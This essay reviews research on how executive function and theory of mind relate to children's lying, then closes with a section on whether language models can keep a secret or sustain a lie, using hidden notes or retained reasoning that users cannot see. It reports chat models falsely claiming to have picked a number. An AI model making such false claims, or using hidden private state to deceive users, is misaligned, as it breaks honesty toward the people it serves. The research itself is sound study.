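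Executive function did not significantly change how much lying impaired memory of the interview. But this is weak evidence that executive function doesn't matter, because the tests of it had reliabilities of only 0.21 to 0.32. In the test meant to measure working memory updating, people named as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, which probably depends at least as much on vocabulary as on working memory.

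Battista and colleagues did find that the effect of lying on memory of the video depended on cognitive flexibility, which they call shifting. They measured it by how much people slowed down when alternating between adding and subtracting. They treat higher scores as better shifting, but by their description of the scoring, a higher score means a greater slowdown and therefore worse shifting. If that description is right, their finding that people with higher scores recalled more of the video would mean the opposite of what they concluded.

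The experiment also didn't test whether liars can repeat their lies. It tested whether they remembered discussing the vehicle, not whether they remembered saying it was a green car. Someone could remember the topic but forget the invented answer, or forget the conversation and still give the same answer again because it is the first one that comes to mind.

Repeating a lie may help people remember having told it. In *The effects of repeated denials and fabrication on memory*, Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues had 121 people lie or tell the truth about details of a video over ten days, discussing some details once and others four times. Overall, repeated lying did not undermine their memory of what they had discussed, but repeated denials impaired their memory of the video itself.

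The kind of false story may also affect what liars remember. *Do liars really remember what they lied upon?* (Battista, 2021) reports that people who had only partly distorted the details had more trouble remembering the interview two days later, while complete fabrication harmed memory of the event. This suggests that changing the truth slightly, which makes a lie easier to construct, may also make the conversation harder to remember.

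Liars can also come to believe what they made up. Battista and colleagues describe experiments in which Polage had people write a false account of an event that they thought had probably never happened to them. One or five weeks later, about half believed less strongly that the event had happened, but 10 to 16 percent believed it more strongly. Someone who fully believes her own story no longer has to keep the truth and the lie separate, and by the usual definition she is no longer lying when she repeats it.

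Researchers have studied some of these effects in children. Battista and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Otgaar and others in which children also showed denial-induced forgetting, and in 1998 Ackil and Zaragoza compared how likely people of different ages were to mistake details they had been made to invent for real memories. But in experiments of this kind, researchers tell participants to lie and later ask them for the truth, so the results show how lying affects memory but don't show whether a child can keep up a lie of her own.

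None of the temptation resistance experiments described here tests that either, because they all question the child soon after she has had the chance to peek. A researcher could test it by asking her the same questions a week later, and separately testing what she remembers seeing and what she remembers saying. Until someone does, the evidence linking working memory to children's lying covers only lies that last a few minutes.

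## How strong the link is, and how far it is separate from theory of mind

Most of the experiments described so far compared a few dozen children, and their results often conflict. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) is a meta-analysis of 47 papers on the subject, with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. The average correlation with lying was r = 0.13 for executive function (94 results) and r = 0.17 for theory of mind (74 results). Both correlations are statistically significant but small.

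### How small the link is

Squaring 0.13 gives 0.017, so differences in executive function account for less than 2 percent of the variation in children's lying. Theory of mind accounts for just under 3 percent. If you picked two children at random, the one with better executive function would also be the better liar about 54 times in 100, when chance alone would give 50. (This assumes that both abilities follow a bell curve.)

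Many of the experiments compared liars with confessors. If half the children in a study lied, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that the average liar scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the average confessor. Williams found a gap of 0.9 standard deviations with her whispering test, and Alloway and colleagues found a gap of about 1.0 for verbal memory. These gaps may be larger partly because the studies used particular ages and tests, but significant results from small studies also tend to be exaggerated.

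A link this weak would also explain why the findings are so mixed. A researcher would need about 460 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13, but the papers in the meta-analysis averaged 108 participants each. A study of that size has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a significant result, so most studies would miss the link even if it were equally strong in every group of children. This may fully explain some of the disagreements between experiments, such as whether the day–night task predicts false statements.

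The average also combines two skills, telling an initial lie and maintaining it. Executive function correlated significantly more weakly with the first than with the second, as one would expect from Walczyk's model.

Theory of mind shows a similar pattern. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14, from 14 cultures, and found a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The link was strongest for lie maintenance and weakest for spontaneous lies, which children tell without an adult's prompting. It did not differ significantly between collectivist and individualist cultures, or between selfish lies and kind ones. The overall figure may be higher than 0.17 partly because the paper included studies of whether children understand what a lie is, and that understanding already requires some thought about what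 the speaker believes.

Lee and Imuta found that lying was more strongly linked to first-order belief than to second-order belief. This fits poorly with Talwar and Lee's stages, in which second-order belief becomes important as lies grow more sophisticated. But the comparison covers all kinds of lying, while Talwar and Lee connect second-order belief specifically with maintaining a lie. Researchers also give second-order tests mainly to older children, most of whom lie in these experiments, so there is little variation in lying for any test to predict.

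### Why a real requirement can give a small correlation

Children may need executive function to lie even though the two correlate at only 0.13. Suppose that nobody can lie without a certain minimum of inhibitory control, that 99 percent of children have that minimum, and that 60 percent of those children lie, for reasons unrelated to their control. Even a perfect test of whether children have the minimum would then correlate with lying at only about 0.12, because nearly all the children who don't lie also have enough control to do so.

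If only half the children had the minimum, the correlation would rise to about 0.52. The size of the link therefore depends on which children researchers test, and it should be largest at ages when many still lack the capacity. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to explain why an earlier study found no relation between lying and either capacity. The children in that study averaged 4.65 years old when first tested, and those in Zhao and colleagues' study were younger. At two of the three sessions, the younger children with better inhibitory control misled the experimenter more often (r = 0.21 and 0.25, after adjusting for age and vocabulary). Both correlations are higher than the meta-analytic average, as the argument predicts, but Zhao and colleagues calculated many correlations in a sample of fewer than 100, so a few would have reached significance by chance.

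Unreliable measurement weakens correlations too. Psychologists estimate the effect with a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.30, the executive-function test has a reliability of 0.5 and the lying measure has a reliability of 0.4, measurement error will reduce the observed correlation to about 0.13. These reliabilities are only examples, but they aren't unreasonably low. Debey and colleagues found a reliability of 0.45 for their stop-signal task, and many studies measure lying with a single question that a toddler may answer at random.

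Lying is hard to capture with a single measure, even in adults. In *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults*, Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2025) asked 114 students how often they lied in general and whether they would lie in each of 12 imaginary situations. The two measures correlated at only 0.18, which was not reliably different from zero. If one measure of lying barely predicts another, we can't expect a memory test to predict either well.

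Better executive function may help children lie while also making them less inclined to. In a McGill University article about pathological lying, Talwar explains that executive function can support deception, while poor self-control can be a sign of trouble holding back from lying. If both effects occur in the same group of children, they will partly cancel out.

There is some evidence of this in adults. Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations*, asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I lie to stay out of arguments with people". Among the 41 non-autistic adults, those with better theory of mind (r = −0.53) or better working memory (r = −0.39) were less inclined to lie. Bagnall and colleagues suggest that such people may be more aware of the harm a lie could do. They may also be more aware of how their answers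 to the questionnaire will look. The study measured only inclination, and a person who rarely wants to lie could still be good at it.

Choice probably matters less once a child has told the initial lie. A child who has denied peeking usually has good reason to avoid naming the toy, so whether she names it depends more on her ability than on her wishes. This may be why both meta-analyses found the strongest links with lie maintenance. It also suggests that the correlation for maintenance is the better guide to what lying requires, although it still has the problems of range and measurement.

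These arguments explain how executive function could be required for lying even though the correlation is small, but they don't show that it is. The correlation could also be 0.13 if executive function merely made lying slightly easier. To tell the difference, researchers would have to look at the children with the least control. If control is a strict requirement, those children should never lie successfully, however much they want to.

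### Why the two capacities are hard to separate

Children who do well on tests of executive function also tend to do well on tests of theory of mind. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate correlation between executive function and the understanding of false beliefs that was similar across cultures. Executive function and theory of mind may therefore each account for some of the other's link with lying, which is 0.13 for executive function and 0.17 for theory of mind.

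If executive function and theory of mind correlate at 0.3, a typical "moderate" value, holding theory of mind constant would reduce the correlation between executive function and lying from 0.13 to about 0.08. Holding executive function constant would reduce the correlation between theory of mind and lying from 0.17 to about 0.14. These estimates are rough because the correlations come from different sets of studies. A researcher would need about 1,100 children to reliably detect a correlation as small as 0.08.

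False-belief tests overlap with tests of executive function. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that in a test such as the Sally story, the child has to hold two alternatives in memory and resist giving the one she knows to be true. A child who blurts out "the box" because the marble is there has failed in much the same way as a child who blurts out "a red dog". So when a false-belief test predicts lying, it may be because both require the child to hold back the truth.

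Adjusting for theory of mind doesn't fully separate its influence from that of executive function. Zhao and colleagues gave children one point or none for each kind of understanding, based on a single story. A child can pass such a test by guessing or fail it by losing track, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the influence of theory of mind. The rest can look like an effect of executive function.

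### Expression and emergence

Psychologists have two main explanations for why executive function and theory of mind are linked. According to the expression account, young children already understand something about false beliefs but need executive function to show it. According to the emergence account, they need executive function to acquire that understanding. For example, a child who can't set aside her own view of a situation may have few chances to notice that other people see it differently.

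The accounts make different predictions about lying. If the expression account is right, a three-year-old may know that she could fool the adult but be unable to stop herself from telling the truth. She should deceive more successfully as soon as the task requires less self-control, as seemed to happen when Carlson, Moses and Hix let children mislead in less habitual ways. Executive function should also predict lying among children who understand beliefs equally well, because they need it every time they lie.

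If the emergence account is right, making the task easier won't help a child who doesn't yet understand that people can be wrong. Executive function should affect lying mainly by helping children learn about beliefs, so it should make little difference among children who understand beliefs equally well.

Williams's results with toddlers fit the expression account better. The liars and confessors had almost identical false-belief scores, yet the liars did better on the whispering and kitten-fetching tasks. But the false-belief tests were too hard for most two-year-olds, and the liars may have been better at understanding something simpler, such as that an adult who was out of the room didn't see them.

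Devine and Hughes found support for both the emergence and expression accounts. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse, as the emergence account implies. The strength of the link also varied with the type of false-belief test, which fits the expression account if some tests take more control to pass. They therefore favour a hybrid of the two. Training studies complicate this conclusion because training either capacity can improve the other, according to *The early development of executive function and its relation to social interaction*.

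If the hybrid account is right, executive function helps children learn about beliefs, and that knowledge helps them lie. Adjusting for theory of mind would then remove part of executive function's real contribution to lying. The 0.08 in the rough calculation above would represent only the part that doesn't pass through theory of mind.

### Deception by autistic people

Autistic people often find tests of theory of mind difficult, so psychologists have studied their lying to see whether deception depends more on understanding minds or on executive function. This approach is imperfect because many autistic people also have difficulties with working memory and other executive functions.

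*Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies with 641 autistic participants. Autistic children do lie. In the studies that used the temptation resistance task, the proportion who lied ranged from 50 percent of 16 children to 93 percent of 15. Three of these studies found that autistic children had more trouble than other children with the follow-up question about the toy, while a fourth found no difference in how plausibly the two groups answered.

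Talwar, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Lie-telling behavior in children with autism and its relation to false-belief understanding*, found that 72 percent of autistic children and 96 percent of the other children lied about peeking. The autistic children were worse at maintaining their lies, and liars had higher false-belief scores than children who told the truth. However, the percentages imply that only about six children confessed, five of them autistic, and according to Bagnall and colleagues, the difference in false-belief scores was not significant within either group. The study is therefore weak evidence that autistic children confess because they don't understand false beliefs.

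Another comparison is probably only weak evidence that autistic children maintain lies in a different way. In *Lie-Telling, Theory of Mind, and Verbal Ability in Children with ASD*, Li, Kelley and colleagues (2009) tested 15 autistic and 28 non-autistic children. Among the non-autistic children, second-order belief correlated strongly with avoiding naming the toy (r = 0.70, after adjusting for verbal ability). Among the autistic children, the correlation was −0.31 and not significant. But a correlation can't show much about what success requires if almost every child fails, and Bagnall and colleagues report, in what appears to be the same study, that only one of 14 autistic liars feigned ignorance.

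Some experiments tried to remove the need for theory of mind. In one version of the windows task, participants had no opponent to deceive and only had to point to the empty box to win the prize. Autistic participants did no better than when they had an opponent, which suggests that their difficulty was in resisting the urge to point at the prize. A later, simplified version didn't settle whether this was the cause, because it found no difference between autistic children and children with intellectual disabilities, or between the conditions with and without an opponent.

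An experiment on sabotage supports the opposite view. Autistic children could physically prevent a competitor from getting a reward, but did worse than other children when they had to mislead the competitor by lying or pointing. The researchers concluded that the children had enough self-control but lacked an understanding of beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, because blocking access to a prize may take less inhibition than giving a false answer about where it is, which requires the child to hold back the true one.

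In a third kind of experiment, participants could hide an object and lay false footprints to mislead an opponent. Only six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults managed the deception, compared with 15 of 16 non-autistic children. Just two of those six could predict where the opponent would look, so the other four had apparently deceived him without being able to say what he would think. They may have followed a rule about covering their tracks, or they may have understood what he would think but been unable to ignore the object's real location when they answered. The researchers thought the second explanation less likely, because the footprints were in plain view and led to the wrong place. In a similar study, however, ten of 12 autistic participants managed the deception and seven of those ten predicted its effect, so results vary considerably between small groups.

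Direct measures of executive function partly support a role for working memory. In one of the reviewed studies, autistic children with better working memory deceived more often in a game (r = 0.62), but inhibitory control was not linked to deception. False-belief understanding also correlated with how often they tried to deceive (r = 0.46), so the study doesn't show that working memory matters instead of theory of mind. Working memory correlated more strongly with maintaining a lie about peeking (r = 0.70), but this result was only marginally significant and seems to be based on only eight liars.

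Bagnall and colleagues suggest that some autistic people compensate by using working memory to deliberately reason out what another person thinks. If so, people could produce the same lie in different ways, and the importance of working memory and theory of mind would vary between them. No study in their review measured such strategies directly.

Autistic people may also lie less for reasons unrelated to either capacity. Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2024), in *The Brunswik Lens Model*, point out that some autistic adults describe lying as painful or frightening, and that others may have had fewer chances to learn when people expect a lie. Their 2025 study fits this explanation. Autistic students reported lying about as often as non-autistic students and did equally well on a planning test, but they felt guiltier about lying, found it harder and were less confident that anyone would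 believe them.

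## Whether executive function causes children to lie better

People who say that executive function helps children lie may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that children who do well on tests of self-control or memory also tend to lie more, or more skilfully. A stronger claim is that executive function improves first and lying follows. The strongest is that executive function causes the improvement in lying, in which case strengthening a child's inhibitory control would also make her a better liar.

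The pooled correlation of 0.13 supports only the weakest claim, that executive function and lying are associated. To find out which comes first, researchers have to test the same children repeatedly. Even if self-control develops first, it may not cause better lying, because something else, such as having an older brother, could lead a child to develop self-control and then, a few months later, skill at lying. The best way to rule out such explanations is to train executive function in a randomly chosen group of children and see whether their lying changes.

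### Following children over time

Zhao and colleagues tested their 97 preschoolers three times, about four months apart. Besides the hide-and-seek task and digit span, the children played a computer game that measured inhibitory control, in which they fed a fish by pressing the arrow for the direction it faced while ignoring the other fish around it. The researchers then examined whether each ability predicted lying at a later session among children who had lied equally often before.

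Zhao and colleagues state in their abstract that inhibitory control predicted the development of lying, but the evidence is marginal. Inhibitory control at the second session predicted lying at the third with p = 0.063, and control at the first session had almost no correlation with lying at the second (0.02). The estimated effect is also small. A child whose control was one standard deviation above average would mislead the adult on about 0.6 more trials out of ten.

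The p-value probably makes the link look more secure than it is, because the researchers calculated 21 correlations between abilities and later lying and seem to have put only the four significant ones into their model.

Working memory did not predict lying at any session. But between the second and third sessions its correlation with lying was 0.19, close to the 0.24 for inhibitory control, so the study is weak evidence that only inhibitory control matters. Zhao and colleagues point out that the game requires little memory, because the child can see the cups while she answers.

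Only 10 percent of the children passed the false-belief test at the first session. Even if those children had misled the adult on every trial, the others must have done so on 3.9 trials on average to bring the overall average to 4.55. So children don't need to pass a false-belief test to do well at this game. They may need to know only that the adult didn't see where the sticker went, or they may have learned which answer wins.

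*Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) suggests that practice matters a great deal. The researchers played almost the same game with 104 children in Zhuji, in eastern China, also three times at four-month intervals. These children were older at the start than those in the first study.

| | Average age in months | Misleading answers out of ten |
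|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first session | 46 | 4.55 |
| Second session | 51 | 6.21 |
| Third session | 54 | 8.43 |
| Wang and colleagues, first session | 54 | 4.18 |
| Second session | about 58 | 7.02 |
| Third session | about 62 | 6.99 |

At 54 months, children who had played the game twice before misled the adult twice as often as children playing for the first time. The samples may have differed in other ways, but much of what these studies call the development of lying seems to be children learning how to win. If so, an ability that predicts the change might be helping them learn the game rather than lie.

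In Wang and colleagues' study, children who understood false beliefs better at one session misled the adult more at the next. This held across both intervals (standardised effects of 0.24 and 0.26) after the researchers adjusted for earlier lying, age, sex, siblings, family background, verbal ability and inhibitory control. Lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. At the first session, however, false-belief understanding and lying were almost unrelated (r = 0.07). If understanding beliefs let children lie straight away, those who understood them better should have lied more from the start. The pattern makes more sense if these children learned more from playing the game. The children also always took the false-belief tests just before the game, which could have given the more perceptive ones the idea of misleading the adult.

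Zhao and colleagues found no such effect of false-belief understanding, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. False-belief understanding correlated with later lying at 0.12 to 0.15 in the first study and 0.21 to 0.27 in the second, and with samples of about 100 children, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Also, so few of the younger children passed the false-belief test at first that it could hardly have predicted their later lying.

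Inhibitory control was unrelated to lying at all three of Wang and colleagues' sessions (r = −0.06, −0.01 and −0.11). They measured it only once, with 40 commands of the game Simon Says, half of which the children were supposed to ignore. Each command was worth up to two points, so a child who obeyed every one would score 40 out of 80. The average was 45. Most of the children therefore showed little sign of holding back, and the test was too hard to distinguish well between those with better and worse control. Adjusting for scores on it also does little to remove the influence of inhibitory control.

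The third study, by Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2019), covered a longer period, testing children at about age four and again two years later. According to Wang and colleagues, it measured polite lies, lies to win a game and lies to cover up a broken rule, along with executive function and false-belief understanding. Neither executive function nor false-belief understanding was linked to lying, either at the same age or two years later.

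Zhao and colleagues argue that most children may already have enough of both capacities by that age. A child who was behind at four could also have caught up by six. Children who lied to win at four tended to do so again at six, but lying to cover up a broken rule was not consistent over time. If a child's behaviour at four doesn't predict whether she will deny peeking at six, her memory span at four probably doesn't either.

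These studies only slightly support the second claim, and they mostly measured how often children misled someone. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has yet established whether theory of mind predicts later lie maintenance. The same is true of executive function, even though it should matter most for maintenance.

### Teaching children about other minds

The best-known training experiment concerns theory of mind. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues played hide-and-seek with three-year-olds and selected 42 who told the truth on all ten trials, even though they lost the treat every time. They randomly assigned these children to learn either about mental states or about quantities and other physical concepts. In one of the lessons, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables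 Young Kids to Lie*, an adult shows the child a pencil box, opens it to show there are no pencils inside, and asks what someone else would think it contains.

The children had six sessions, one every other day. When they played hide-and-seek again, those who had learned about mental states misled the adult on about six trials in ten, and the others on fewer than two in ten, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). A month later, the first group still misled the adult more often.

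The researchers assigned children at random, so earlier influences, such as an older brother's behavior, can't explain the difference. But the Association for Psychological Science notes that the experiment doesn't show which components of the training mattered. The lessons may have exercised inhibitory control as well as theory of mind, because false-belief questions also require a child to hold back what she knows.

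The effect is also surprisingly large. Lying scores in Zhao's and Wang's samples had standard deviations of 4.6 and 4.1 at the first session, so a gap of more than four trials is about one standard deviation. If the pooled correlation of 0.17 between theory of mind and lying captured the full effect of theory of mind on lying, training that raised theory of mind by a whole standard deviation would raise lying by only 0.17 standard deviations. The correlation may greatly understate how much such training helps children who haven't yet begun to deceive, which is plausible because the researchers selected those children. Or the training may have done something else too, such as given children the idea that they could gain from an adult's ignorance.

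In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with 66 children aged nine and ten. All of them had admitted to disliking a present an adult gave them, such as a bin bag or a piece of crumpled paper. Half then spent four weekly lessons discussing what story characters thought and felt, while the other half discussed stories about physical events.

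Two weeks after the lessons, the researchers gave the children another bad present. Children scored one point for saying they liked it and a second for backing this up plausibly. Those who had discussed thoughts and feelings averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21. Six months later the difference had disappeared (0.38 and 0.44).

Some of the lessons may have taught lying more directly than intended. The researchers removed a story about a white lie because it was too close to the test, but they kept one in which a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that the friend's mother needs her at home. Also, one student teacher taught the whole first group and another taught the whole second group, so the difference between the groups could partly reflect the teachers.

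Gao and colleagues also measured working memory and inhibitory control before the lessons, and neither predicted who lied afterwards. This is weak evidence against a role for executive function, because the sample was small and most nine-year-olds probably have enough of both to say "I like it".

### Learning to deceive by playing

In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, Ding and colleagues also had children just under three years old on average play ten rounds of a hiding game every day for ten days. Most made little or no attempt to deceive at first, but by the tenth session they had worked out how to do it for themselves and were deceiving systematically. Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, writes that a few worked it out on the first day and some were still losing at the end. The children who learned fastest had the best theory of mind and inhibitory control.

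This study comes closest to showing that executive function helps children start to deceive, because it recorded the change as it happened, which a study with sessions four months apart can't do. But it didn't experimentally change children's control, so the fast learners may have been brighter in general, or better at understanding what the adult wanted.

A child who keeps losing the game also has to notice that her answer isn't working and try the other one. Executive function should help with that in any game, including one with nobody to deceive. Researchers could test this by giving the same children a version in which a machine dispenses the treat whenever they press the button beside the empty cup. If executive function predicted learning equally well there, it would be helping children change a losing strategy, which is useful for lying but not specific to it.

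Some evidence also suggests that lying improves executive function. In a separate experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, Ding and colleagues selected 42 children, about 40 months old on average, who showed no initial ability to deceive. All of them played a hiding game with an adult on four consecutive days, but the researchers taught only half, chosen at random, how to trick the adult. Only the children who were taught to deceive improved on tests of executive function and theory of mind.

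If practice at lying improves self-control, early liars' extra practice could explain part of the correlation between lying and self-control. Wang and colleagues are sceptical because the researchers retested the children the day after training ended and may have measured only a brief effect of practice. I also think the untaught children were probably less motivated at the retest, because they had just spent four days losing.

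They may have put less effort into the tests as a result. Over the longer intervals in Zhao and colleagues' study, children who lied more did not go on to develop better executive function.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have trained children's executive function and then measured their lying. The claim that executive function makes children better liars therefore rests on indirect evidence: the experiments that reduced the self-control needed to mislead someone, the fast learners in the ten-day study, and one marginal result from following children over time.

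Training executive function might also make honest children lie indirectly, because it can improve theory of mind, and training theory of mind can make honest children lie. But indirect effects are usually smaller than the effects they depend on, and the lessons that made children lie may have taught more than theory of mind.

A direct test would need to be large. Suppose a training programme raised executive function by half a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.13 reflected the full effect of executive function on lying. The programme would then raise lying by 0.065 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 7,400 children for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If the true effect were 0.5, because poor tests and mixed ages had hidden most of it, about 500 children would be enough. In either case, an experiment with 42 children would probably miss the effect.

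Researchers could improve their chances of detecting an effect of executive function training by choosing children who are likely to have weak executive function, and by scoring what happens after the first lie. For example, they might train three-year-olds who denied peeking at a hidden toy but then named it, and test whether these children later give themselves away less often than a group who played other games. They would also have to measure theory of mind before and after, to tell whether the training helped children hold back the truth or realise what the adult knew.

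### Children who could lie but don't

Some of the 42 honest three-year-olds in the 2015 experiment may have been able to lie but unwilling to. Ding and colleagues describe them all as unable to lie, whereas South Carolina Public Radio calls them "unable or unwilling". An unwilling child gives the same honest answer as an unable one, so a researcher who only counts lies can't tell them apart.

The fading effect in Gao and colleagues' experiment looks more like a change in willingness than in ability. A ten-year-old who can say in the autumn that she likes a crumpled piece of paper still knows how to say it in the spring. The trained children's scores on the story test also fell, from 6.5 to 3.8 out of 8, roughly where they had started. The lessons may have made them pay more attention to other people's feelings for a few weeks without giving them a lasting ability.

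Better executive function can even make children lie less. *Longitudinal associations between impulsivity and lie‐telling in childhood and adolescence* followed 1,148 young people, aged 9 to 15 at the start, for a year. The more impulsive ones went on to lie more often to parents, friends and teachers, and about cheating. However, participants reported their own impulsivity and lying. Impulsive children may also simply do more things they need to lie about.

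Executive function improves with age, but older children aren't necessarily quicker to lie. *Functional neural networks of honesty and dishonesty in children* used a guessing game in which 40 of 59 children lied at least once, and age did not predict which ones. Among those who lied, the older children started later but lied more in total. If a lack of ability had been holding children back, the older ones should have started sooner. They seem to have been more reluctant at first, and less so once they had begun.

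According to PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*, Tan, Ding and Heyman found that children deceived less when an adult had given them permission to do so. Permission may have made the children think about whether deceiving was right, or they may have concluded that their opponent would now expect a trick. Permission can't have reduced their working memory or inhibitory control, so the difference must lie in what they chose to do.

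Whether children deceive may also depend on their relationships. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* describes an experiment with children from an indigenous people of Namibia. When their interests conflicted, the children mistrusted what their peers told them, which suggests they knew their peers might mislead them, but they did not deceive their peers themselves. The children knew one another well, and the researchers speculate that concern for their reputation may have played a part.

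Researchers could separate ability from willingness by testing each child twice, once when she is free to choose whether to deceive and once when an adult asks her to fool somebody. A child who tells the truth in the first test but deceives successfully in the second can lie but prefers not to. A child who tries to deceive in both tests but keeps pointing at the treat probably lacks the ability, and she is the one training in inhibitory control should help.

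## What does the work of memory and inhibition in a language model

To keep up a lie, a child has to remember what she said and hold back what she knows. A language model can reread what it said, so remembering is easier for it. But an ordinary chat model has nowhere to keep a secret it has just made up. It also isn't obvious that a model would have to hold back any tendency to tell the truth in order to lie.

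### Rereading instead of remembering

Each time a user sends a message to a chat assistant, the software gives the model the whole conversation again to continue. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where else a model might keep something during a conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same for every user and don't change while it runs. The hardware also saves intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, but those results follow entirely from the text and the weights, so the model could work them all out again by rereading.

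A model can therefore reread a denial from forty messages ago if the conversation still fits in the context window, so it has little need for the kind of memory that digit span measures. Models also recall this text well. In a list-learning test in *CogBattery* (2026), language models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first trial, while people recalled 7.2. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models remembered more than people across a series of classic experiments, even when the researchers asked the models to imitate human behaviour.

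A model can often find the truth it has to hide just as easily. If a company's hidden instructions mention a fault in a product, the model can read about the fault on every turn of the conversation, although the customer can't. If the truth is general knowledge, such as the capital of Australia, it is in the model's weights. A model has difficulty when it has to make something up during the conversation and keep it secret, because that takes private state, meaning information that a system keeps from one turn to the next and that the other party can't see.

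### Thinking of a number

When a user asks a chat assistant to think of a number from one to ten, it will typically reply that it has picked a number. In a plain chat, only that reply carries over to the next turn. If the reply doesn't include the number, the model has to answer the next question without the number.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They asked each model to think of a number from one to ten, then asked whether it was a particular number. They did this 200 times for each number, starting a new conversation every time. A model that picks a number and answers honestly should say "yes" to exactly one of the ten possible questions, so its ten probabilities of saying "yes" should add up to 1. For example, a model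 that picks seven 60 percent of the time and three 40 percent of the time should say "yes" to seven with probability 0.6 and to three with probability 0.4.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always denied having picked whichever number they were asked about. A model with no number and a model lying about its number could both produce this pattern. But some of the other totals suggest that there was no number. A model that had picked one would score about 1 whatever the range. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 on the original range, but its total rose to 2.18 when Huang and colleagues changed the range to one to three, and fell to 0.08 with one to twenty.

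*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chat model can't reliably keep a secret word if its only input is the public conversation. Suppose the model is hosting a game of hangman, the board shows "_ A T", and the player guesses C. The model must accept the letter if the word is "cat" and reject it if the word is "hat". But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model is equally likely to accept the letter in both, and it can't reliably give the right answer for whichever word it was supposed to have chosen.

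The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "cat" would stay consistent, because it could choose the same word again on every turn. GPT-4o nearly did this with numbers. When Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness in its answers, it accepted seven in 89.5 percent of conversations, six in 8.5 percent, and almost never any other number. A model can keep a secret this way without storing it, but anyone who has played before can guess the secret.

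### What notes and retained reasoning change

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models had settled on a word by playing four turns of hangman and then making several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular one of five that fitted the board, including the one it had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. They also used a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness and answers questions about symptoms.

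They tested GPT-OSS 20B and 120B and Qwen3 32B and 235B (sizes in billions of weights). They ran 50 games for each combination of model, method and task. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| What the model could use besides the new message | Hangman (percent) | Diagnosis (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| Conversation plus one of four existing memory tools | 0–14 | 0–50 |
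| Conversation plus all its earlier reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| Conversation plus private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100 | 18–96 |

The memory tools barely helped with hangman because they save and retrieve what someone has already said in the conversation, which doesn't include the secret word. Retained reasoning and private notes worked because the model could write the word down where the player couldn't see it. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the retained reasoning was about ten times as long.

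Giving a model a private place to store a secret wasn't always enough. Qwen3 32B did badly at the diagnosis game under every method, and Baldelli and colleagues found that without private notes it often revealed the illness outright. Models also have to use the space they are given. Qwen3 32B passed only 6 to 12 percent of hangman games, depending on the editing tool, when it could choose when to write notes, but 76 to 92 percent when the software made it update them every turn.

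Whether a current assistant has private state depends on both the model and the software around it. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that in November 2026 many systems still discarded a model's reasoning after each turn. But OpenAI let developers keep it, and newer Claude models kept it by default.

Reasoning can also help without the model carrying anything over from earlier turns. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and rearrange them over several turns, as in a magic trick that makes two of the final numbers match each other regardless of the starting numbers. DeepSeek-V3 gave matching numbers in 4 of 150 attempts, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. DeepSeek-R1 didn't need to remember anything, because it could choose four numbers at the end and work through every step in writing. A model could similarly wait until someone asks about a false story before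 inventing its background.

### Staying consistent without a secret

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice, in which it had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it had to report how many digits were in the right place and how many were in the number but in the wrong place. ChatGPT replied in every game that it had picked a number, but within seven turns no number fitted all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the experimenters guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted most of its earlier answers. At the end of the fifth, it replied that it had forgotten the number.

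The five games show that "I've picked a number" can be false without being a lie, because nothing in them suggests that ChatGPT had any information about whether it had a number. The reply may be closer to a toddler's reflexive "no". All five games were in Turkish on one account, so they can't show how often this happens in general.

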